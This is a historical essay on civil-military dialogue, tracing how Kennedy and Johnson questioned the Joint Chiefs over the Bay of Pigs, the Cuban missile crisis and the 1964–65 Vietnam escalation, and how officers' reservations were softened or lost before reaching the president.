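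When a PBS NewsHour interviewer suggested that Cohen had hand-picked brilliant men, he replied that an average politician could still take war seriously and apply "relentless common sense". He pointed to Lincoln, who asked what the army was trying to do and how it was going to do it. This reasonably answers the worry that only a genius can question military plans. But Lincoln also won, so his example does not resolve the selection problem.

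### Does Cohen license micromanagement?

The Globalist's reviewer accuses Cohen of wanting civilians to micromanage even the tactical direction of a war, and says that Rumsfeld and his deputies used the book to discredit cautious officers. The first charge misreads Cohen, who wants civilians to question military decisions rather than dictate them. But he trusts civilians to judge prudently which details to question, and an official who already distrusts generals can easily read that as permission to micromanage. Even Garrity, who understood the distinction, ended by advising George W. Bush to "become a pain to your generals".

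Questioning burdens officers as well. Brooke wrote in his diary in September 1944 that Churchill had "only got half the picture in his mind" and talked absurdities, though Brooke also thought England would have been lost without him. Cohen answers, in a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Fighting Men*, that even a leader's immediate subordinates only dimly understand the pressures on the person at the top. Brooke and Churchill may each have been missing something the other knew, so they had reason to keep talking, even though answering Churchill took hours of Brooke's time.

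Civilian leaders can question one part of a plan aggressively and still leave the rest unexamined. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, Cohen returned to his argument after the invasion of Iraq, in the afterword to the 2003 paperback. He judged that the unequal dialogue had been at work under Rumsfeld and had produced a "swift and relatively cheap victory on the battlefield", but also noted that American forces had been unprepared for the collapse of order. In the *Washington Post* in 2005, he admitted that he had recommended a policy without enough regard for whether the people in charge could carry it out. He had not imagined that civilian and military leaders would treat the period after combat as secondary. The Claremont reviewer observes that under Cohen's own model, a president or secretary would have demanded answers on these points.

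Cohen still supports questioning generals in his 2016 account of Churchill, but he makes a more modest claim for it. He concedes that Churchill's military judgement was not "invariably or even frequently superior" to that of his subordinates. On this view, a leader can be wrong more often than the generals and still improve their plans by making them explain their reasoning.

### Duties on both sides

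Civilian questioning depends on officers answering honestly, and military life does not make that easy. Churchill thought that a military staff's whole way of thinking rested on "subordination of opinion". Connelly, a historian and former officer, therefore amends Cohen's idea. His "unequal professional dialogue" applies the same obligations between a general and a colonel as between a president and a general. Officers who learn to disagree candidly with their superiors, and to hear disagreement from subordinates, will know how to do the same with politicians.

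Connelly thinks that officers, besides giving accurate answers, must sometimes say that an objective is unsuitable or costs too much. They normally treat objectives from above as fixed and discuss only how to achieve them. Civilians should let them challenge political assumptions as well as military ones, but officers may not reject or ignore a political judgement because they think it mistaken. Cohen adds that they should argue in private. When General Stanley McChrystal lost his command in Afghanistan in 2010 over remarks to a journalist, Cohen said in The American Interest's *Presidents and Their Generals* (2010) that much of what McChrystal had said was true, but that he should never have said it in public.

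Connelly's amendment relies on habit and conscience, and he gives an example of how both can fail. Before the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, General René Cogny began to doubt an operation he had proposed himself. His staff wrote a hard-hitting analysis of its dangers. Cogny withheld the analysis from his superior, General Henri Navarre, and sent him a cautious memorandum that raised some of the problems without seriously challenging the operation. A minister in Paris could have questioned Navarre closely and still not learned what Cogny's staff believed.

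## What did Kennedy learn between the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis?

John F. Kennedy inherited from Dwight Eisenhower a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro, who had taken power in Cuba in 1959 and moved towards the Soviet Union. The CIA wanted to land about a thousand Cuban exiles on the south coast, near the town of Trinidad, where they would hold a beachhead, attract volunteers and set off a general uprising. Two weeks into Kennedy's presidency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, an assessment of the plan that left out the odds one of their officers had calculated.

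### What "fair chance" meant

On 31 January 1961 CIA officers briefed a small group from the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Chiefs. The group concluded that the exiles could hold their ground for four days if they had complete surprise and total control of the air. According to Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 1961–1964, General Earle Wheeler, the director of the Joint Staff, wanted an overall verdict and suggested the word "fair". When he asked for something more, Brigadier General David Gray put the chances of ultimate success at 30 per cent. Wheeler told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, that the plan was "basically sound" but did not mention the odds.

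The Chiefs sent their evaluation to McNamara on 3 February. The State Department published the full text as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* in its series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The Chiefs assessed the landing itself favourably and gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". They also wrote that ultimate success would require a sizeable uprising or substantial follow-on forces, that they knew the exiles' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports, and that the supply arrangements were "marginal at best".

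The annexes were bleaker than the summary. Only 18 of the 826 men in the ground force had supply duties, and none of the rifle companies had practised an amphibious landing. In the annexes, "fair chance" referred only to holding the beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and encourage uprisings, but the summary applied the phrase to the whole plan.

Poole thinks McNamara probably noticed the word "favorable" but did not realise that "fair" meant odds of more than two to one against. The Chiefs had put most of their reservations in writing but had not told him what those reservations added up to.

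The Chiefs had other doubts. On 10 January the head of the Air Force, General Thomas White, had told his colleagues that he saw little hope of a successful uprising. In late February an Air Force officer visited the exiles' bases and put the odds against the air strike achieving surprise at 85 to 15. He warned that a single surviving Cuban plane could sink part or all of the invasion fleet. The Chiefs' February judgement of the air plan had assumed surprise. They told McNamara that the visiting officers' reports were generally valid, but repeated that the initial assault should succeed.

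### The landing site moves

On 11 March Kennedy turned down the Trinidad plan because it would expose the American role too openly, and he asked for a quieter landing, preferably at night. The CIA produced alternatives within days. On 15 March, after a twenty-minute briefing, the Chiefs approved their staff's evaluations of three of them. They rated the Bay of Pigs, on a swampy stretch of coast about eighty miles west of Trinidad, as the best of the three, but thought none as good as the original plan. McNamara misread this as a preference for the Bay of Pigs over Trinidad.

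Two of the assumptions behind the February assessment no longer held after the landing site moved. The plan still needed an uprising, but the Chiefs wrote in their evaluation of the new site that the exiles could expect no sizeable, immediate help from the local population. The Chiefs had also reasoned in February that a failed landing need not draw in American forces, because the exiles could retreat into the mountains near Trinidad and join guerrillas there. On the third day of the invasion, Lemnitzer told Kennedy that it was time for them to do so. He was surprised when Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, replied that the men were not prepared for it.

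Lemnitzer later recalled that on 4 April, before a meeting with Kennedy, he had argued vigorously with an assistant secretary of state against the Bay of Pigs. The official told him that the president had already decided, so Lemnitzer did not raise the matter with Kennedy. Lemnitzer had a reputation to protect when he told this story, but if it is accurate, the president's principal military advisers had a strong objection and their chairman made it to an official who could not act on it.

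About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April. The previous afternoon, Kennedy had cancelled the air strikes planned for dawn on the advice of Secretary of State Dean Rusk, without consulting the Chiefs. Castro's remaining aircraft sank the ship carrying the exiles' reserve ammunition, and the fighting was over by 19 April. Castro's forces captured nearly the whole brigade. Clearer advice in February might have stopped the operation, but Kennedy's own late changes also weakened a plan that was already poor.

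### What Kennedy could have asked

Kennedy brought in General Maxwell Taylor, a retired head of the Army, to investigate. The other members were Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother; Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy; and Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Burke and Dulles were therefore examining their own conduct.

Lemnitzer told the inquiry that the Chiefs had appraised the CIA's plan, and that approving it was not their job. Burke, also one of the Chiefs, thought they had met their formal responsibility, "but morally, they did not", and he regretted accepting oral briefings when he had wanted a document to study. The inquiry concluded that the Chiefs, by going along with the plan, gave others the impression that they approved of it. Kennedy later told his military aide that he had not known enough to ask the right questions, and that the Chiefs had not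 volunteered their opinions as he thought they should.

Kennedy did not need much military knowledge to ask the right questions. He could have asked what odds "fair" meant, what would happen if the Cubans did not rise up, and whether the people vouching for the exiles had watched them train. When the landing site changed, he could have asked whether the Bay of Pigs was better than Trinidad or only better than two other substitutes, and where the men would go if they lost the beach.

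Kennedy asked two questions of this kind on 16 March. He asked Burke about the chances of success, and Burke said about 50 per cent. He also asked what would happen if the invaders were pinned down on the beach. By Burke's account, those at the meeting decided not to evacuate them, "because there was no place to go".

The estimate Kennedy got was much more optimistic than Gray's estimate for a plan the Chiefs considered better. If Kennedy had also asked Gray, who was at the same meeting, he might have heard a different figure and could then have asked the two officers to explain the difference.

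### What Kennedy changed

In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 55*, Kennedy (1961) told the Chiefs that he now wanted their advice on their own initiative as well as on request, and that it should reach him "direct and unfiltered". He made them as responsible for defending the country in the Cold War as they were in conventional war, and told them to contribute to the success of paramilitary programmes, so they could no longer treat an operation like the Bay of Pigs as somebody else's plan. A Chief who attended a meeting alone had to represent the judgement of them all. Kennedy also regarded the Chiefs as "more than military men" and expected them to help fit military needs into the wider situation.

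This last instruction departs from Huntington's division of labour, under which officers leave policy to civilians. Kennedy took most of the wording from the Taylor inquiry. The memorandum addressed the Chiefs' silence, but a staff officer could still describe a 30 per cent chance of success as "fair".

Kennedy also changed his military advisers. On 26 June 1961, two days before he signed the memorandum, he made Taylor his Military Representative, a new post. Taylor was not supposed to come between the president and the Chiefs, but Kennedy now had a general of his own choosing on the White House staff. On 1 October 1962 he made Taylor chairman of the Joint Chiefs and sent Lemnitzer to command NATO forces in Europe. By then General David Shoup of the Marines was the only one left of the five men who had reviewed the Cuba plan.

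Civilians gained influence as well. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* describes a small, loosely organised National Security Council staff and says that several of its members often saw Kennedy in person. During the missile crisis he also consulted people whose jobs had little to do with war plans, including the secretary of the Treasury, two veteran specialists on the Soviet Union, and Dean Acheson, Truman's former secretary of state.

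Kennedy and the Chiefs remained as far apart even when the advice became franker. When Taylor asked the Chiefs in April 1962 whether the United States should invade Cuba, they said it should do so as soon as possible and could do so without risking general war. Kennedy had told Lemnitzer a few weeks earlier that he might need the troops for Berlin or elsewhere.

### The meeting of 19 October 1962

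On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Three days later he met the Joint Chiefs for 45 minutes and recorded the conversation. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes the transcript.

The Chiefs had settled their position that morning, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*. They wanted American aircraft to make a surprise attack on a wide range of military targets and the Navy to impose a complete blockade. They wanted to warn the British prime minister, and possibly the West German chancellor, two hours beforehand. They disagreed about invasion, which Taylor resisted.

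Taylor opened by presenting this plan to Kennedy and admitted that the strike might not destroy all the missiles and would damage America's alliances. Kennedy explained at length why Berlin worried him more than Cuba. West Berlin was a Western enclave inside communist East Germany, and American forces could not hold it against a determined Soviet attack. If he bombed Cuba and the Soviets took Berlin, he said, his only remaining choice would be to fire nuclear weapons.

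General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, disagreed. He thought a weak response in Cuba would encourage the Soviets to push harder on Berlin. When Kennedy asked how the Soviets would retaliate, LeMay said they would not if the United States made clear it would fight for Berlin. He also said a blockade would lead "right into war" and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. The remark was especially pointed because Kennedy's father, as ambassador in London, had supported that agreement.

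Kennedy did not respond to the comparison but returned to the likelihood of a Soviet reprisal. He said the Soviets could not let the United States destroy their missiles and "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything". LeMay cited Lebanon, where American marines had landed in 1958 and the Soviets had stayed out. The precedent was weak because the marines had met no opposition, while a strike on Cuba would kill Soviet soldiers. Taylor expected the Soviets to do something to save face, though less than Kennedy feared.

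The other Chiefs largely supported LeMay. Admiral George Anderson, Burke's successor, said that the Navy could carry out a blockade, but that a blockade would do nothing about the weapons already on the island. Wheeler, now head of the Army, said that combining a surprise strike, a blockade and an invasion carried the lowest military risk. Shoup's position was less clear. He asked how the government would explain attacking Cuba over these missiles when it had lived for months with a much greater threat from the Soviet Union itself, but he also said that removing the threat in Cuba would take a large force.

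Kennedy then separated options that the Chiefs wanted to combine. He said the Soviets would respond differently to a strike on the missiles alone, a strike that also destroyed Cuba's aircraft, and an invasion. LeMay answered that it made no sense to leave the aircraft intact. When Kennedy asked how effective a strike on a missile base would be, LeMay said, "I think we can guarantee hitting them."

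Two days later Taylor told Kennedy that the best the Air Force could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. American intelligence believed that there were 48 missiles in Cuba and had located 30, so 21 would be left if the intelligence was right. The estimated size of the operation had also grown. On the night of 16 October the Joint Staff had calculated that an attack on the medium-range missiles and nuclear storage sites would take 52 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), but this left out the flights needed to protect the bombers and suppress air defences. General Walter Sweeney, who would have directed the attack, now estimated that a strike on the missile sites would take 250.

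Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs did not persuade each other on 19 October. After Kennedy left the room, with the tape still running, Shoup complained that somebody had to keep the civilians from acting "piecemeal". But Naftali and Zelikow think Kennedy came out less sure of the blockade, and before leaving Washington he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, to keep the air strike available as an option.

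### Civilians who wanted to bomb

Civilians were not always more cautious than officers during the missile crisis. Naftali and Zelikow report in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* that the first White House meeting that day ended with the Pentagon set to study a quick air strike. McNamara argued there that air strikes had to come before the missiles were operational, while Taylor warned against the "deep mud" of an invasion.

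The civilians were still divided on 19 October. Bundy had changed his mind overnight and now wanted an air strike, as did Acheson, the Treasury secretary Douglas Dillon and John McCone, the new director of the CIA. McNamara favoured a blockade. Robert Kennedy objected to a surprise attack because it would resemble Pearl Harbor. The advisers split into two teams, which each wrote the case for one option and then criticised the other's draft. On 20 October Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered preparations for an air strike and an invasion in case the blockade failed.

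### What nobody in the room knew

The Chiefs had a good count of the weapons visible in photographs. They knew much less about the Soviet troops and the short-range nuclear weapons meant to repel an invading force. The right-hand column below comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, which Poole revised with much material that became available long after the crisis.

| Soviet forces in Cuba | What the Chiefs heard or said on 19 October | What historians later established |
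|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles | 16 launchers with two missiles each | 24 launchers planned; 36 missiles delivered |
| Light bombers | 21, of which 17 were still in crates | Six nuclear bombs for them on the island |
| Short-range cruise missiles | Three groups, "primarily for coast defense" | 80 nuclear warheads on the island and 40 more at sea |
| Short-range rockets | No mention of nuclear warheads | 12 nuclear warheads on the island |
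| Soviet personnel | No figure in the audible parts of the recording | About 50,000 planned, with four motorised regiments and two tank battalions |

The figure of 50,000 comes from the Soviet plan, not from a count of the men ashore that October. A Soviet ship had brought 98 nuclear bombs and warheads for short-range use on 4 October, ten days before the spy plane's flight. American invasion plans called for two airborne divisions, an infantry division and a larger force of Marines and armour. Wheeler's lowest-risk course would have sent them towards these nuclear weapons when no one in Washington knew the weapons were there.

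Kennedy's civilian advisers did no better. The leaders considered nuclear storage sites as targets, so they took seriously the possibility of warheads for the long-range missiles. But no one in the audible parts of the 19 October recording asked whether the short-range weapons might have warheads too, a question a non-expert could have asked.

Kennedy had better information about who would die in a strike on the missile sites. Intelligence officers reported at a meeting on 23 October that only Soviet personnel manned them, according to the transcript edited by Zelikow and May.

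Poole thinks the Chiefs were right about Berlin and the civilians were wrong. When the crisis broke, Soviet leaders thought only about responses in the Caribbean, and he finds no evidence that they prepared a reprisal against West Berlin. This counts against Kennedy's main argument on 19 October, but Moscow was reacting to a blockade, and no one can know what it would have done if an air strike had killed hundreds of its soldiers.

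### Better questions, or a general to manage the Chiefs?

One reading is that the Bay of Pigs taught Kennedy to distrust confident advice, which made him a better questioner. His handling of the two crises supports this reading. In March 1961 he accepted Burke's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of success, but in October 1962 he pressed LeMay on how the Soviets would respond, separated the options and heard the opposing cases before he decided.

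Distrust was probably only part of the reason, though. Kennedy also had photographs instead of third-hand reports, advisers who disagreed openly, and nearly two years' more experience. His questions missed the danger from short-range nuclear weapons altogether. The blockade protected American troops from those weapons by keeping them off the beaches, but that was as much luck as good questioning. Still, Kennedy's doubts about his information gave him a reason to prefer a step he could follow with a strike later.

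A less flattering reading is that Kennedy stopped trying to repair his relations with the Chiefs and used Taylor to manage them. Poole and Andrade (2013) write in *Chairmen in Crisis* that Taylor saw himself as the agent of his civilian superiors, that he served Kennedy by "controlling the Chiefs" during the missile crisis, and that some of the service chiefs did not trust him. This is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's demand for direct, unfiltered advice. In the official history, Poole calls the improvement under Taylor "temporary and personal, not institutional and permanent".

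Taylor looks better in the record of the crisis than that suggests. On the evening of 16 October he told Kennedy that the Chiefs would rather do nothing than bomb only the missiles, and then gave his own view on invasion separately. On 20 October he argued for the strike they wanted. After losing the argument, he told them it was "not one of our better days" and that he had promised Kennedy their support. Kennedy seems to have heard the Chiefs' views even when they were absent.

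The arrangement worked because Kennedy trusted Taylor and Taylor reported views that he himself did not share. Neither man's job formally required this. The channel that Lyndon Johnson inherited in November 1963 was not broken, but it depended heavily on Taylor, whom the service chiefs tended to regard as the civilians' representative to them.

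## Did civilians defer to the Joint Chiefs over Vietnam, or ignore them?

The official histories and the notes of Lyndon Johnson's meetings give some support both to the officers who blamed civilian meddling for the American defeat in Vietnam and to Eliot Cohen, who blamed civilians for not testing the army's strategy. When Johnson became president in November 1963, the American-backed government of South Vietnam was losing ground to communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong, who were receiving men and supplies from North Vietnam. By the summer of 1965 Johnson was bombing the North and sending American troops to fight in the South.

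### The Chiefs' advice in 1964

On 22 January 1964 the Joint Chiefs told McNamara that the United States was fighting "on the enemy's terms" and should drop many of its "self-imposed restrictions". They proposed bombing North Vietnam and possibly sending American troops into combat in the South. According to Poole and Andrade, Secretary of State Dean Rusk made no commitment, replying that his department would always be prepared to consider such proposals.

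The Chiefs disagreed about how big a war they were proposing. On 4 March Johnson told them that basic decisions would have to wait until after the November election, and that he wanted to keep North Vietnam off balance without starting another Korean War. LeMay of the Air Force and General Wallace Greene, the head of the Marines, expected a war like Korea, while Taylor, the chairman, did not. Wheeler of the Army and Admiral David McDonald of the Navy were unsure. Since Johnson had just said this was the outcome he most wanted to avoid, he had good reason to make LeMay and Greene explain why they expected it.

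Later that month McNamara proposed more help for South Vietnam but no open attacks on the North. The Chiefs wrote that they did "not believe that the recommended program in itself will be sufficient" without early action against North Vietnam. Taylor told Johnson in a note that the Chiefs found the programme acceptable but that "it may not be sufficient", which turned their prediction of failure into a possibility. Wheeler's "fair chance" had a similar effect at the Bay of Pigs, but Taylor's note did pass the reservation on to Johnson, who could have asked what "may not" meant.

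In April LeMay and Greene wanted to expand operations immediately, and the other three did not. McNamara saw no need to resolve the dispute because the existing programme matched the majority's view. In June the four service chiefs, without Taylor's support, sent him a paper that called for destroying North Vietnam's will and capability to support the insurgency. Taylor had held up an earlier version while he and McNamara were at a conference in Honolulu, and the director of the Joint Staff suspected Taylor wanted to keep it out of the discussions there. Taylor then sent McNamara his objections to the paper. The service chiefs wanted to destroy the targets, but Taylor thought limited strikes could show North Vietnam's leaders what they stood to lose and leave them a reason to cooperate.

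McNamara therefore had both arguments in writing, but the service chiefs had little chance to argue theirs with the president. From February 1964 Johnson discussed the war at informal Tuesday lunches with McNamara, Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser. He invited none of the Chiefs, and even their chairman did not attend regularly until late 1967.

### Doubts that got lost

Wheeler became chairman in July 1964, when Johnson sent Taylor to Saigon as ambassador. He worked to get the service chiefs to agree, which sometimes hid their disagreements. That September General Harold Johnson, the new head of the Army, argued that the war would be won in South Vietnam and along its borders. If moderate pressure on the North failed, he thought, heavier pressure would only increase the North's support for the Viet Cong. This challenged the whole case for bombing. But when Wheeler described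 the split at the White House on 9 September, he made it sound like a disagreement only about timing. He said two of his colleagues had accepted Taylor's argument against overstraining the weak Saigon government for the moment.

The Joint Chiefs' own war-gaming staff had also given them reasons for doubt. In April and September 1964 it ran two games, Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64, in which teams of officials and officers played the American and North Vietnamese governments. *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), H. R. McMaster's history of how the United States entered the war, describes both. Bombing did not make the North Vietnamese side give up, and each side kept escalating. Bundy and LeMay both took part in the September game. The games could not prove that bombing would fail, because their results depended on the players' guesses, and LeMay could reply that a sudden, heavy attack would have worked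 better. But the results gave both the Chiefs and the civilians reason to reconsider their plans before they acted, and neither group changed its plans in response.

In November a group of officials offered Johnson three options: carry on as before, bomb the North hard and fast, or bomb it gradually while offering to talk. Only the Chiefs favoured the second. Wheeler warned that with gradual bombing the two sides might escalate in turn until the United States was in the larger war anyway, without the advantage of early strikes on airfields and fuel stores. He was largely right, but that does not show that the Chiefs' faster campaign would have succeeded.

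On 27 November, Greene raised with the other Chiefs the more basic question of whether South Vietnam was the right place to make a stand. He said victory would mean turning the conflict into an American war, and if the public was not ready for that, the United States might have to leave and face the communists somewhere else. None of his colleagues took up the point, and Poole and Andrade found no record of Wheeler raising it with Johnson. They think a chairman who had pressed it might have changed the course of events. Raising it would have been within Wheeler's job, because Kennedy's instruction that the Chiefs should be "more than military men" was still in force.

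Wheeler presented the case for fast bombing at the White House on 1 December. His paper predicted a communist victory unless the United States acted soon against the North. Johnson listened and asked questions, but Wheeler left convinced that the president and his civilian advisers had made the decision before the meeting. He told the other Chiefs that he had met "no disagreement in this paper at all except to the course of action recommended". Six days later Johnson announced the gradual approach. He had heard the Chiefs' advice and did not defer to it, but if Wheeler was right, the advice came too late to affect the decision.

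### The request for an army

According to *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions*, a 2019 study of McNamara's part in the war, 23,300 American advisers were in Vietnam at the start of 1965. Sustained bombing of the North began in March, and the first Marines landed to guard an air base. General William Westmoreland, the American commander there, asked on 7 June for reinforcements that would bring the total to about 150,000, because the South Vietnamese army was crumbling.

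The next day Johnson's advisers could not agree how fast it was crumbling. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1965), which a senior CIA official wrote after the meeting, McNamara put desertions at 10,000 a month and Taylor at 3,000 to 4,000. Someone from the State Department asked when a growing American force would make this a "white man's war". Taylor said he did not know, and that this was why he preferred to build up slowly. Bundy saw that a slow build-up could still reach an unacceptable size.

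Herring (2015), in *The War Bells Have Rung*, finds no optimism in the recordings of Johnson's telephone calls from the summer of 1965. Johnson told McNamara that nobody thought 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 troops would end the war, and he predicted that each request from the military would lead to another. Yet Herring finds no sign that he seriously looked for a way out. When McNamara warned on 30 June that escalation carried a very heavy risk, Johnson replied that it was not as big a risk as "walking out", and McNamara agreed. In the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's transcript of the call, *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 30 June 1965*, McNamara also gives his lesson from the Bay of Pigs: "We went in with too little force." Kennedy had drawn a different lesson from the same failure, which was to distrust confident advice.

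In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, McNamara (1965) set out three options: withdraw on the best available terms, hold on with about 75,000 men, or expand substantially. He recommended expansion. By 20 July he wanted about 175,000 American troops in Vietnam that year and "perhaps 100,000" more in early 1966, according to Vassar's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*, and he left open further deployments after that. Westmoreland could not give a final figure either. He told Wheeler that even 44 battalions would not be enough and that he could not predict how many would be, according to The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans.

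### The meeting of 21 July 1965

Wheeler was the only serving officer present when Johnson met his senior advisers on 21 July. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, handwritten by Johnson's aide Jack Valenti, show that the president started well by asking what had made the decision necessary, what results it would bring and what the alternatives were. But he asked these and several other questions at once, and McNamara responded by showing him a map of who controlled the countryside.

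Many of the later questions were good too, and most of them needed no military training.

| What Johnson asked | Answer in the notes | Follow-up missing from the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Why would North Vietnam not match 100,000 more Americans with 100,000 of its own men? | Wheeler: larger enemy units would "allow us to cream them" | Why would the enemy gather in large units if that would destroy them? |
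| How likely were more North Vietnamese troops? | Wheeler: "50-50", though sending a quarter of the army south would be foolhardy | How many more Americans would the plan need if they came? |
| Did the CIA have people in North Vietnam? | Its director: "Not enough", though he thought the information reliable | What was the estimate of 50-50 based on? |
| Would a larger force not lose more men? | Wheeler: more men made smaller losses likelier | What casualties did the planners expect? |
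| Could a Western army win in the jungle without good intelligence? | None; Johnson told McNamara and Wheeler to ponder it | When would they report back? |

When Johnson asked whether the enemy would cancel out the reinforcements, Wheeler first replied that this would be welcome because it would create more targets. This was a weak answer, since by that reasoning almost anything North Vietnam did would count as good news. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, had already asked that morning whether the Viet Cong might avoid big battles, as they had against the French. Wheeler said that under constant harassment "they will have to fight somewhere". McNamara then admitted that nobody knew what tactics the Viet Cong would use against 175,000 Americans, and the discussion moved on even though the plan depended on those tactics.

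That afternoon, Rusk argued that there was no need to worry about massive casualties when the Americans could not find the enemy. This contradicted Wheeler, whose plan required finding the enemy and fighting him in large units. The Americans could not count on both light casualties and victories. Valenti's notes do not show anyone pointing this out. He may have left out some follow-up questions, but he recorded Ball's exchanges at length, which suggests he was not simply omitting disagreement.

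Johnson gave Ball a full hearing. Ball predicted a long war that the United States would not win, and he showed Johnson a chart of American casualties and public support during the Korean War. He suggested making proposals that the South Vietnamese government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He expected the country to fall under communist control afterwards. Johnson asked whether the United States would look like a "paper tiger" if it broke the word of three presidents. Ball thought it would look worse if guerrillas defeated the most powerful country in the world.

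The hearing was probably less open than it appears. *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, an annotated call transcript in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, reports that Bundy had advised Johnson to "listen hard" to Ball and then reject his proposal. On 17 July McNamara's deputy had cabled him in Saigon that Johnson currently intended to approve the troops. Still, Johnson kept asking questions whose answers could have embarrassed the plan's supporters, which would be odd if he only wanted to stage a unanimous decision. He may have sincerely wanted reassurance about a decision he had all but made.

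### The Chiefs' turn

Johnson met the Joint Chiefs and the civilian heads of the services the next day. Notes of the meeting appear in Villanova University's *Telephone conversation between the President and Senator Fulbright*, a collection of papers from Johnson's presidential library that opens with that call. The Chiefs said a good deal, and some of it should have been alarming.

McDonald said more troops would turn the tide, but also that "we can't win an all out war" and that the aim was to force the enemy to negotiate. Paul Nitze, the civilian secretary of the Navy, put the chances of turning the tide at 60 to 40. General John McConnell, LeMay's successor, did not know whether the requested forces would bring a satisfactory outcome. He conceded that bombing the North had achieved less than expected, which he blamed on the choice of targets.

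Greene then gave the clearest estimate of the day: "5 years—plus 500,000 troops." He thought the public would support it. McNamara had just described a plan for 100,000 more men and a possible second 100,000. In the notes, Johnson next asked how to explain the stakes to the American people. He did not ask Greene how he had reached the figure or whether the other Chiefs agreed with it. At least one probably did, since McNamara wrote in his memoir, *In Retrospect*, that Harold Johnson had given the president the same estimate in March and that it had shocked everyone who heard it.

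The best exchange concerned China. General Harold Johnson doubted that the Chinese would enter the war, and the president replied that MacArthur had not thought so either. When the president asked what the United States would do if they did, the general was silent for a long time before saying, "we have another ball game." The president said he had to allow for the possibility. McNamara then estimated that meeting a Chinese intervention would take 300,000 men in addition to those fighting the Viet Cong. Here the president's persistence exposed a gap in the plan and produced an estimate of the troops needed to fill it.

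He was less persistent on the main question. "But I don't know how we are going to get that job done," he told Harold Johnson. In the same remark he also raised Chinese manpower, whether this was the best place to fight, the shortage of allies and whether other countries could stop supplying North Vietnam. McNamara answered the last point, about shipping, but nobody explained how the troops would get the job done.

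Herring thinks that Johnson brought in the Chiefs only after he had made up his mind, to secure their acquiescence. On 28 July he announced reinforcements but rejected the recommendation of both McNamara and the Chiefs to call up the reserves, because he feared that a debate in Congress would endanger his domestic programme. According to Herring, Harold Johnson considered resigning over this. Regular private meetings between McNamara and the Chiefs began only on 20 September, nearly two months after the announcement, as the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1965) of that date shows. At the first one McNamara "wondered what lies ahead for US troops".

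### Clark Clifford asks again

By early 1968 about half a million Americans were in Vietnam. At the end of January the communists attacked cities across the South in the Tet offensive. They suffered very heavy losses, but the scale of the attacks shocked Americans who had heard that the war was going well. Wheeler returned from Saigon in February and requested about 206,000 more troops. Johnson asked Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer who was about to replace McNamara, to lead a review.

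In *A Viet Nam Reappraisal*, a 1969 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Clifford described the questions he had asked the military. Nobody could assure him that 206,000 men would be enough, and nobody knew how many more might be needed or when. They told him that the enemy could match the increase and probably would, and that bombing alone could not end the war. When he asked for the plan for victory, he learned that the only plan was to wear the enemy down until they gave up, and no one would say how long that might take.

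Johnson had asked much the same question in July 1965, about whether the enemy would match American troop increases. Clifford could compare the answers with nearly three years of fighting, and he spent days on the subject instead of a few hours. He also treated "we don't know" as a reason to doubt the request, while Johnson had accepted uncertainty as unavoidable.

The review did not change policy at once. RallyPoint's *Task force sends memo to the president*, on an online network for people in the military, says that Clifford's group advised sending 22,000 men and making the rest depend on events, which was a way to postpone the decision. The missing answers had more effect on Clifford himself, who spent the rest of the month trying to persuade Johnson to negotiate. On 31 March Johnson announced only about 13,500 more troops, stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam, and said he would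 not run for re-election.

Clifford's account deserves some caution. He had opposed the escalation in July 1965, when, Herring reports, he warned Johnson of 50,000 American dead, and in 1969 he had reason to present his later change of mind as the product of careful inquiry. That March, the request also leaked to the *New York Times*, an anti-war challenger nearly beat Johnson in the New Hampshire primary, and most of the veteran statesmen Johnson consulted told him to start getting out. Herbert Schandler's history of the decision, *The Unmaking of a President* (1977), shows that Wheeler wanted many of the requested men to rebuild the reserve in the United States but did not make this plain to Johnson. Questioning helped to expose the weakness of the case for more troops, but it might not have stopped the increase without Tet and the political crisis.

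### Deceit, resolve or too little argument?

McMaster was a serving Army officer when he wrote *Dereliction of Duty*. He accuses Johnson and McNamara of deceiving Congress and the public, and the Chiefs, whom he calls "five silent men", of letting them do it. In his account, rivalry between the services kept the Chiefs from agreeing on an alternative, and they accepted gradual escalation hoping it would lead to the stronger measures they wanted.

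The charge of deception is well founded. Johnson kept secret the April 1965 decision to let the Marines do more than guard bases, and Herring describes him flatly denying to Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, that he had authorised offensive operations. On 28 July he told reporters that policy had not changed, six days after hearing McNamara call the plan "a major change in US policy".

Describing the Chiefs as "silent" is harder to defend. Poole and Andrade, who wrote for the chairman's own history office and so had an institution to protect, reply that LeMay and Greene argued with their superiors constantly, and that speaking to the public was not the Chiefs' job. The memoranda support them. McMaster says that Wheeler did not put the Chiefs' view forcefully on 1 December 1964, but predicting defeat seems forceful. Taylor's softened note in March and Wheeler's version of the September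 split are better evidence for McMaster. The Chiefs said a great deal about bombing but, as a body, much less about how many men and years the war would take, and their chairmen sometimes left out the doubts that civilians most needed to hear.

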